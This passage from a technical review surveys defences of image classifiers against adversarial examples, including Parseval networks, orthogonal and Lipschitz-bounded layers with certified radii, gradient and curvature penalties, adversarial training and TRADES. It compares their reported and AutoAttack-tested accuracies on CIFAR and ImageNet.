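A later variant is for networks whose final layers users discard. In self-supervised learning, for example, a network learns general features from unlabelled data, and someone else then trains a classifier on those features. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, proposed penalising only the layers up to the features. They aimed for robustness to black-box attacks, a weaker goal than resisting an attacker who has the weights.

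### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, tried to keep the gain of every hidden layer at or below 1. They used the soft orthogonality penalty that Singh and colleagues later used to lower κ, but applied it as a separate correction after each training step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

The correction changes each singular value σ to σ(1 + β − βσ²), which raises values below 1 and lowers values slightly above it. With β = 0.5, a singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one correction and 0.995 after two. Brau and colleagues point out that repeating this step is a known algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. But Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 on the CIFAR datasets, so one correction moves 0.8 by less than 0.0001, while minimising the training loss keeps moving the weights in other directions. The singular values ended up close to 1, but the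 method did not guarantee that they stayed at or below 1.

Parseval networks also change convolutions and residual connections. A one-dimensional convolution with filters of width 2k + 1 uses each input number up to 2k + 1 times, which can raise the gain by a factor of √(2k + 1), so Parseval networks divide the output by that factor. Residual networks add each block's output to its input. The sum of two branches with a gain of 1 can have a gain of 2, and ten such additions in a row can produce a gain of 1,024. Parseval networks take a weighted average of the branches instead.

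Cisse and colleagues tested the networks with FGSM and gave the perturbation budget as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 40 decibels the perturbation's length is 1 per cent of the image's, and at 33 decibels it is 2.2 per cent. Even the larger perturbation changes each colour value of a typical image by at most about 3 levels out of 255. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Data | Training | Ordinary, 40 dB | Parseval, 40 dB | Ordinary, 33 dB | Parseval, 33 dB |
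|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 76.6 | 81.8 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.8 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 44.6 | 55.4 | 34.5 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 56.7 | 58.9 | 51.8 | 39.6 |

The gains of up to 11 points mostly disappear when both networks also have adversarial training, and on CIFAR-100 at the larger budget the Parseval network does 12 points worse. All these figures could be far too high, since a network with a similar penalty lost almost all its accuracy when Lee and Chandrakasan switched from FGSM to PGD. The evidence for any soft penalty comes from attacks like these, so the penalty needs to be tested against an attacker who adapts to it.

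### Hard constraints and orthogonal layers

A hard constraint builds the bound into the network. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato et al. introduced in 2018, divides W by its estimated spectral norm before using it. That turns diag(10, 0.1) into diag(1, 0.01), so the layer has a gain of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. An orthogonal layer is stricter because all its singular values are 1, which makes κ 1 as well. A square orthogonal matrix also preserves the length of every vector.

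One way to guarantee orthogonality is to train an unconstrained matrix θ and convert it into an orthogonal W, for example by taking the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has a single free parameter t, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle t, so W remains a rotation however training changes t. After training, the designer can compute W once and store it, so many of these methods add no computation when the network is used.

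Orthogonal layers also preserve the length of gradients. To find the gradient with respect to the input, backpropagation multiplies by Wᵀ at each layer, which doesn't change the gradient's length if W is square and orthogonal. The matrix diag(1, 0.5), by contrast, halves the second component each time, so ten such layers shrink a gradient in that direction by a factor of 1,024.

This matters for certificates because the certified radius is the margin divided by the product of √2 and the Lipschitz bound, whether or not the network reaches that bound. If the bound is 1 but the margin grows by only 0.001 per unit of distance from the decision boundary, an image can be far from the boundary and still get a tiny certified radius.

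Suppose a network has a single output, its weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1, and its slope is 1 almost everywhere. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proved that each weight matrix can then be replaced by an orthogonal one, whose singular values all equal 1, without changing the function the network computes.

### A certificate from one forward pass

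Suppose a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 assigns an image class scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3. The margin between the top two scores is 0.7, so the certified l2 radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. Computing it requires only the forward pass that classifies the image. No change shorter than 0.49 can alter the predicted class, even if the attacker knows the weights, has useful gradients or runs a million steps.

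The guarantee covers only l2 changes up to that size. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, so moving every value by 8 levels, the usual l∞ budget, gives an l2 change of 1.74, well outside the radius. Researchers often report certified accuracy for an l2 budget of 36/255, which allows a change of 36 levels in one colour value or about 0.65 of a level in all of them. A certified prediction can still be wrong, so certified robust accuracy counts only images that are both correctly classified and certified.

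The proof also requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but power iteration gives an estimate from below. For the matrix diag(10, 0.1), stopping at the first estimate would give 7.07 instead of 10 and make every certified radius 41 per cent too large. Gram iteration avoids this problem by bounding the spectral norm from above. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in the software for GloRo, an earlier certified method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images at a budget of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that budget. Rounding errors can also invalidate a certificate, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic.

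### The objection that layerwise bounds restrict the network

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argued that bounding a network's Lipschitz constant by the product of its layers' norms rules out many functions a robust classifier might need. They first showed that a small Lipschitz constant does not by itself prevent large certificates. If images of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies them all correctly, with a guaranteed radius of c/2. For 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away in the l2 norm, which would allow a radius of about 2.29, sixteen times the usual 36/255. The function in their proof essentially memorises the images and would probably do badly on new ones.

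In practice, they fell far short of such radii. They trained a two-layer network on MNIST with a penalty on the product of its layers' norms. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified radii up to a point, then only reduced accuracy. Adding layers helped little. The certificates were no better on the training images than on the test images, so the networks were failing to fit even the training data.

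Huster and colleagues' theoretical explanation starts from the absolute value function |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). In the l∞ norm, the first layer has a gain of 1 and the second a gain of 2, so the layerwise bound is 2. They prove that no ReLU network that computes |x| can have a lower bound. For a function of one input, they add the sizes of all the changes in slope to the absolute slopes at both ends, and show that the total is at most twice the layerwise bound. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and each end adds 1, so the total is 4 and the bound is at least 2. A zigzag with ten corners and slopes of 1 and −1 also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its layerwise bound must be at least 11.

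They extended the result to the l2 norm by assuming that a matrix's l2 gain is never larger than its l∞ gain. This is false for the first layer of their own example, which has an l∞ gain of 1 and an l2 gain of √2. Anil and colleagues later gave a valid proof for the l2 norm. It covers single-output networks in which every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, and every activation acts on one number at a time, never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If the gradient of such a network has norm 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear, so it can't compute |x|. ReLU meets the conditions on activations, and it loses part of the gradient wherever it replaces a negative number with zero.

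### Changing the activations and the loss

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the gradient's norm during backpropagation. For example, a network with groups of two can compute |x|. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), GroupSort puts |x|/√2 first and −|x|/√2 second, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Both linear layers have a spectral norm of 1. With the same first layer and the same limit on the last layer's norm, a ReLU network can output at most |x|/2, because ReLU sets the negative number to zero.

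Sorting can still compute ReLU, since sorting the pair (x, 0) and keeping the larger number gives ReLU(x). *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) also notes that GroupSort can reproduce ReLU.

Anil and colleagues proved that suitably constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof is for the l∞ norm and doesn't carry over directly to the l2 norm that most certificates use. They also report that *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proved a similar result for residual networks with ReLU, so ReLU remains possible in some designs. Both results are for functions with a single output, whereas a classifier has an output for each class.

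Another approach is to compute a tighter bound than the product of the layers' norms. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives one that is provably tighter, but it requires a lot of computation during training for very deep networks or many classes. Like the product, it is a single constant for all inputs, so it can be pessimistic for any given image.

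A network that can represent a robust classifier still needs a suitable loss to learn one. If its Lipschitz constant is 1, certifying an image at a budget of 108/255 requires a margin of 0.60. With two classes, the softmax converts that margin into a confidence of only 65 per cent, so the ordinary cross-entropy loss still rewards a wider margin. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 raises the margin to 6 and the confidence to 99.8 per cent, so training can concentrate on images that lack the required margin. Some losses also subtract an offset from the correct class's score during training, so that this class must outscore the others by a set amount.

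In *LiST* (July 2026), Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues show how much this choice matters. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 1/32 has the same effect on the loss as allowing a Lipschitz constant L of 32, so they vary L directly. Their method adjusts L after each pass through the training data until the network's confidence matches its accuracy on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 from starting values as far apart as 0.01 and 10. The table compares the method with networks with a fixed L, all based on ResNet-18, and gives percentages for CIFAR-10 with l2 budgets.

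| Network | No attack | AutoAttack, ε = 0.5 | Certified, ε = 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| LiST | 86.6 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| LiST with an offset of 3 | 76.9 | 53.0 | 63.1 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.0 | 61.9 | none |

The L = 4 network beats the L = 1 network in every column, so the tightest constraint doesn't produce the most robust network. With L = 128, the layerwise bound certifies almost no images at a budget of 0.14, yet about a third of the images withstand AutoAttack at 0.5. If AutoAttack is roughly right, the network is robust on many images that the bound is too loose to certify. Adversarial training does much better than LiST under AutoAttack at similar ordinary accuracy, but it provides no proof of robustness. LiST's certified figure is uncertain,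 since another table in the paper gives 25.8 per cent for what appears to be the same setting.

### Certified accuracy at larger scale

In *LipNeXt* (January 2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson answered the objection mainly by building larger networks. Earlier certified networks were mostly small, and making them larger soon stopped helping. The largest LipNeXt network has 2 billion parameters.

LipNeXt uses only operations that keep the Lipschitz constant at 1. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Its activation takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the others unchanged. The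 linearity theorem doesn't apply because the absolute value falls as well as rises. LipNeXt also avoids transformers' attention layers, which in their standard form have no finite Lipschitz constant.

The orthogonal matrices stay orthogonal throughout training, apart from small errors. Each update keeps only the part of the gradient tangent to the set of orthogonal matrices, then multiplies W by the exponential of a small matrix, which rotates W slightly. Because the updates are small, the optimiser can approximate the exponential accurately enough with the first few terms of its series. It removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

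The table gives the results in per cent, with l2 budgets.

| Data | Parameters | Generated training images | No attack | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
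| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | not given | not given |

A separate ImageNet network, trained for a budget of 1, had 41.0 per cent ordinary accuracy and 22.4 per cent certified accuracy. The earlier network that Hu and colleagues compare it with has 51 million parameters and reached 14.2 per cent certified accuracy. At 36/255, they claim a lead of 3 points on ImageNet, but LipNeXt leads by half a point over another earlier network in their table, which was trained with generated images and reached 40.7 per cent certified accuracy with only 86 million parameters.

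Larger networks did better only with enough training data. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the 256-million-parameter network certified 43.3 per cent of images at 108/255, while a network a quarter of its size certified 45.9 per cent.

With generated images added to its training data, the largest CIFAR-10 network matched the 93.0 per cent ordinary accuracy of the unconstrained ResNet-18 that Chiron and colleagues trained. Layerwise bounds therefore needn't reduce accuracy much on CIFAR-10, although avoiding the loss here took a far larger network and extra data. On ImageNet, raising the target budget from 36/255 to 1 for a larger certificate still cut ordinary accuracy by 16 points.

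## Penalising the sensitivity of the whole network

A bound on every layer's gain applies to all possible inputs, including noise images that nobody needs to classify. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, explain why this can restrict a network more than necessary. An ideal robust classifier would give almost constant scores around the images of each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes. Those sharp transitions would give it a large Lipschitz constant, even though no small change to a real image would reach them.

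Other penalties therefore limit the slope of the whole map from pixels to scores, but only at the training images. The map can still be steep elsewhere, including at new images.

### From the loss to a gradient penalty

A small change δ to an image x raises the loss J by about g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value when δ points in the direction of g. An attacker with an l2 budget of ε can therefore raise the estimated loss by up to ε‖g‖₂. With an l∞ budget of ε, the FGSM step raises it by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. For g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.01, the two increases are 0.05 and 0.07.

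Adding the estimated increase to the training loss gives the input-gradient penalty. For an l∞ budget, the network minimises

J(x) + λε‖g‖₁

With λ = 1, the penalised loss is the linear estimate of the loss at the FGSM image, so training with the penalty approximates training on FGSM images without generating any.

In 1991, Drucker and LeCun added a squared version of this penalty to the loss to improve accuracy on new data, long before anyone used it against attacks. Their method, double backpropagation, takes a derivative of a derivative. It first backpropagates from the loss to the input to compute g, then backpropagates through that whole calculation to find how each weight affects the size of g.

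A network with a single hidden unit shows which parameters this second pass can adjust. Let its score be w₂φ(w₁x + b), where φ is the activation function. The slope with respect to x is w₁w₂φ′(w₁x + b). If φ is the ReLU and the unit is active, φ′ is 1 and the slope is w₁w₂. A small change in b does not affect this slope, so training on the penalty cannot move the point where the ReLU switches off by adjusting b. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the same result for several ReLU layers, where a penalty on the slope of a score gives the constant vectors no training signal. With a smooth activation, φ′ varies gradually, so b does affect the penalty.

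### Penalising the Jacobian

A network can reduce the input-gradient penalty by enlarging its scores, which masks the gradient without making the network more robust. Penalising the slopes of the scores themselves avoids this problem. These slopes form the Jacobian D, a matrix with one row for each class and one column for each input number. Its squared Frobenius norm, ‖D‖²_F, is the sum of the squared slopes.

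Computing D exactly takes one backward pass per class, or a thousand for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, recount that Gu and Rigazio proposed the penalty as a defence in 2014 but found it too expensive, and penalised each layer's Jacobian instead. Hoffman and colleagues estimate the norm from a random projection. They draw a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per class, multiply each score by its entry and add up the results. One backward pass from that single number gives vᵀD, and averaging over v gives

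‖D‖²_F = C · E‖vᵀD‖²₂

where C is the number of classes. For D = diag(10, 0.1), the vector (1, 0) gives an estimate of 2 × 100 = 200, and (0, 1) gives 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. Their average is 100.01, the exact value.

A single draw is noisy, but the errors largely cancel across a batch. With batches of 100 digits, one projection per image gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. On MNIST, training with the penalty took about 1.3 times as long as training without it, and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 it took about twice as long. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) had already used a random projection to improve ordinary accuracy. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives a version that multiplies D by random vectors in the input space, which takes only forward passes.

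On MNIST, the penalty reduced the Jacobian's Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 1.1 and left accuracy on unperturbed images at about 99 per cent. That reduction is hard to interpret on its own, because dividing every score by 30 would shrink the norm about as much without changing any decision.

The attacks are better evidence. Hoffman and colleagues used PGD with budgets up to 32/255 and the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack. The penalised network withstood both better than an adversarially trained network did. But the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, because they had trained it on FGSM perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel, less than a twelfth of the largest PGD budget.

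### Why a small gradient at the image is not enough

Suppose the loss rises with a slope of 0.1 within a distance of 0.01 from an image, and with a slope of 10 beyond that. Extrapolating from the gradient at the image gives an increase of 0.003 at a distance of 0.03, but the actual increase is 0.201.

A small gradient can make a network look robust when it is not. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. Ten steps of PGD failed on 0.25 per cent of them. The l1 norm of the gradient averaged 0.03 at those images, compared with about 3,000 where PGD succeeded. AutoAttack then succeeded on every image, including those where the small gradients had stopped PGD.

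To account for the change in slope, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, add a second-order term:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the answer in a two-class problem, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which measures the strongest upward curvature in any direction. If the approximation holds, the smallest successful l2 change has a length of at least

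(‖g‖₂ / ν) · (√(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖₂²) − 1)

The bound is exact when the gradient points in the most curved direction. With c = 1 and a gradient of length 1, the distance is 1 when the curvature ν is 0, 0.5 when it is 4 and 0.25 when it is 24. As the gradient shrinks to zero, the distance approaches √(2c/ν), so with c = 1 and ν = 200, an image with zero gradient is 0.1 from an error.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also measured how adversarial training affects curvature. They trained a ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10, then trained it further on attacked images, which greatly reduced the curvature of its loss. Before the further training, with a budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 38.0 per cent under one-step FGSM but 0.2 per cent under 20 steps of PGD. Afterwards it was 61.0 and 56.9 per cent. If the loss is nearly linear throughout the budget, one step finds almost the same point as twenty. The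 network became more robust as its loss became less curved, which is more evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

### Penalties on curvature and on departures from linearity

CURE, the curvature regulariser of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance h away in a direction z:

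‖∇J(x + hz) − ∇J(x)‖²₂ / h²

The finite distance is important because the scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and would not show a nearby bend. In the example with slopes of 0.1 and 10, the second derivative at the image is zero, but comparing the slope there with the slope at a point 0.02 away shows the full change. On CIFAR-10, only a few of the Hessian's 3,072 eigenvalues are large, so CURE concentrates on directions where the loss is likely to curve strongly.

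Local-linearity penalties compare losses instead of gradients. In a version by Rocamora and colleagues, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues use as a measurement, the program picks two random points within the budget, x + η₁ and x + η₂, and a third point on the line between them. It penalises the squared gap between the loss at the third point and the value interpolated from the other two:

(αJ(x + η₁) + (1 − α)J(x + η₂) − J(x + αη₁ + (1 − α)η₂))²

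The gap is zero if the loss is linear. Qin, Martens and colleagues had introduced local linearity regularisation, a penalty based on the same idea, in 2019.

In their 2022 work on low-curvature networks, Srinivas and colleagues introduced a measure of curvature that does not depend on the scale of the loss. It is the spectral norm of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient.

All these penalties sample a few points near each training image, so they cannot rule out a steep slope elsewhere within the budget. A curvature bound that holds for every input limits how steep the slope can become anywhere in that budget. If the gradient of a function can change by at most β per unit of distance, the function can rise by at most ε‖g‖₂ + ½βε² within an l2 budget of ε, where g is the gradient at the original input. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates such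 bounds from the individual layers and uses them both as a penalty and to certify predictions. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the network's curvature bound is the sum of the layers' bounds. The activations must be smooth, because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero and no finite β can bound its rate of change there.

### Which gains survived AutoAttack

Croce and Hein re-tested CURE, local linearity regularisation and Jacobian adversarially regularised networks (JARN), a method that trains the Jacobian to resemble a natural image. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with an l∞ budget of 8/255, and includes the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

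| Method | Network | No attack | Published | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | ResNet-18 | 80.41 | 36.3 | 33.70 |
| CURE | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.11 | 41.4 | 38.50 |
| Local linearity regularisation | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28 | 52.81 | 52.84 |
| JARN | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79 | 15.5 | 0.26 |
| Adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |

CURE lost slightly less than 3 points on each network, about as much as adversarial training, so most of its gain is real. In its designers' own tests with 20 steps of PGD, CURE was 4 to 7 points behind adversarial training, although they had called its robustness comparable.

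The network trained with local linearity regularisation was the only deterministic model in the study whose result held completely. It scored almost 9 points higher than the adversarially trained network, but the two have different architectures, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

JARN's apparent gain in robustness came from testing it with too weak an attack. Croce and Hein retrained the network from its designers' code, and their improved version of PGD, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss, was enough to reduce its accuracy to 2.06 per cent.

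### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

Roth and colleagues connect these penalties with adversarial training. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, an input change δ moves the scores by exactly Dδ. The largest movement within an l2 budget of ε is therefore ε times the spectral norm of D. Power iteration on D would find the most sensitive input direction, and a PGD attack does something similar. Its forward pass computes the scores, its loss determines a direction u in which to push them, and backpropagation computes Dᵀu.

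For other norms, the spectral norm generalises to the operator norm ‖D‖_{p,q}, the largest lq norm of Dv over all inputs v with an lp norm of 1. An l∞ attack corresponds to p = ∞. Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training with PGD is equivalent to penalising this norm, as computed by power iteration, under three conditions:

- The budget is so small that every allowed input lies in the same linear region as the original image.
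- The step size tends to infinity, so that each step keeps only the newest gradient direction.
- The attack maximises the distance between the clean and the perturbed scores, measured in the l1, l2 or l∞ norm.

Standard adversarial training does not meet these conditions. It uses finite steps and usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, and even FGSM images tend to lie outside the original linear region. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence still holds approximately while D stays nearly constant within the budget. In their measurements, this was true of adversarially trained networks but not of ordinary ones. The theorem may therefore describe a network late in adversarial training better than one at the start.

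Roth and colleagues compared adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the spectral norm of D at each training image, matching the two for accuracy on unperturbed images. The two were about equally robust to a ten-step PGD attack. Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, which treats each layer separately, gave little more robustness than ordinary training and hardly changed the singular values of D. Roth and colleagues report that longer attacks led to the same conclusions, though PGD alone can overestimate robustness. The penalty on D saves no time over adversarial training, since both need several passes through the network for each image.

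A network can become more sensitive to attack even as the Frobenius norm of D falls. If D has ten singular values of 1, its squared Frobenius norm is 10. If it has one singular value of 3 and the rest are zero, the squared norm is 9, but an attacker can move the scores three times as far. Roth and colleagues therefore expect a Frobenius penalty to protect less well than a spectral one. They also expect little from an input-gradient penalty, because one gradient is equivalent to a single round of power iteration, which usually gives a poor estimate of the most sensitive direction.

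### Gradient penalties with smooth activations on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that an input-gradient penalty can do much better than this suggests. They trained Swin-B, an image classifier of the transformer type with smooth activations, on ImageNet with the loss

0.8 J(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖g‖₁

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 converts the budget to the rescaled pixel values that the network receives. Dividing the formula by 0.8 shows that the penalty corresponds to a linear estimate for a budget of 6/255, half as large again as the one in the main test. The network saw only unperturbed images. Adversarial training used three steps of PGD per image, and both methods started from the same kind of pretrained network.

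| Training | No attack | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the gradient penalty was 4.5 points behind adversarial training and took 63 per cent as long per batch, which was still about two and a half times as long as ordinary training. A stronger penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 52.48 per cent but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points.

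Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether smooth activations explain the result by replacing the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape. They briefly retrained every version, then applied the gradient penalty or adversarial training. The figures are for ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, no attack | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
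|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing the ReLU activation raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the gradient penalty, but by only 1 or 2 points with adversarial training. With ReLU, the network could not learn to classify even unperturbed images well at this penalty strength. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to the jumps in ReLU's slope, which prevent gradient descent from reliably reducing the penalty. They also needed an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate, so poor optimisation may explain some earlier failures of gradient penalties.

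The robustness does not appear to come from gradient masking. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks increased their success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks increased it by 0.08. Images prepared against the adversarially trained network left accuracy at 63.59 per cent, while white-box PGD reduced it to 54 per cent. Accuracy also fell towards zero as the perturbation budget grew. The method's designers ran all these tests, and they relied on AutoAttack rather than an attack built for this defence.

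The penalty also made the loss much less curved, although it depends only on the slope at the image. The ratio of curvature to gradient fell from roughly 10,000 in the ordinary Swin-B to about 2, almost the same as after adversarial training. Over a short distance from the image in the direction of an attack, however, the slope and the curvature both rose faster in the gradient-penalised network than in the adversarially trained one, which probably explains much of the penalised network's remaining disadvantage.

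On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and perturbations of up to 8/255, the penalty gave 39.60 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and adversarial training gave 42.05 per cent. Without an attack, the penalised network was much more accurate, at 77.74 per cent against 69.81 per cent. But that advantage depends on comparison with a weak adversarially trained network. Croce and Hein had tested another team's adversarially trained ResNet-18, which scored 83.34 per cent without an attack and 43.21 per cent under AutoAttack.

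Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried controlling the gradient's direction without limiting its size. They trained Swin-B to align the gradient of a class score with the edges in the image, since the gradients of robust networks tend to be largest there. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 35.02 per cent, up from zero with ordinary training. They take this as evidence that image-like gradients directly cause robustness. However, a network trained with JARN also had image-like gradients and almost no robustness, so such gradients cannot be sufficient for robustness.

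## Adversarial training as the standard of comparison

Researchers usually judge a new penalty or layer by whether it improves on adversarial training, because most other defences lose far more of their reported robustness than adversarial training does under well-designed attacks. The best gradient penalty came within 5 points of adversarial training on ImageNet but did not surpass it.

### One training step

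Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average loss low even after an attacker has made the most harmful change to each image that the budget ε allows. For an l∞ budget, Mądry and colleagues wrote this as

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's.

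In each training step, PGD attacks a batch of images, often 128, while the weights stay fixed. The attack on each image starts from a random point within the budget. After about ten attack steps, the program computes the loss on the perturbed images and updates the weights to lower it. The updated network has slightly different weak points, so the program discards the perturbed images and attacks the next batch from scratch.

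The weight update treats each perturbation as a constant, although the perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. If one perturbation is worse than all others, a tiny change in the weights changes the maximum loss at the same rate as it changes the loss at that perturbation. The theorem applies only if the attack has found the worst perturbation. If PGD misses it, the update lowers the loss at a less harmful perturbation and may not lower it at the worst one.

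Every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Ten steps and one weight update therefore take eleven pairs of passes, compared with one pair in ordinary training. The three-step version that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used took 3.9 times as long per batch as ordinary training, close to the expected factor of four. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this extra computation as the reason the method is hard to apply to large networks and datasets.

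### TRADES

Adversarial training never looks at the unperturbed images. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses one loss term for accuracy on clean images and another for stability under attack:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ J(θ, x, y) + β · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the sum of pᵢ(x) log( pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(x + δ) ) over the classes. It is zero when the attack leaves the probabilities unchanged. The attacker now tries to change the network's answer, whether or not it is right. β weights stability against clean accuracy.

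For example, suppose two networks classify an image into one of two classes. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, and network B gives it 0.6. An attack reduces both to 0.5.

| Loss | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 2.31 | 0.63 |

The two networks have the same adversarial training loss. The TRADES loss is lower for the more accurate network A when β is 1 and for the more stable network B when β is 6.

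The advantage of TRADES over adversarial training is smaller than published results suggest. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, lists a TRADES network with 53.08 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 9 points above Mądry and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture. But when Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, trained that architecture with both methods and the same settings, TRADES reached 49.33 per cent and adversarial training 48.18. On Tiny-ImageNet, TRADES was slightly behind. Other differences in training probably explain most of the 9 points.

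### Why it has survived stronger attacks

An adversarially trained network is an ordinary network at test time, with no added discontinuities, randomness or long loops to interfere with gradients. Adversarial training also makes the loss less curved near the training images, so PGD finds adversarial examples more reliably.

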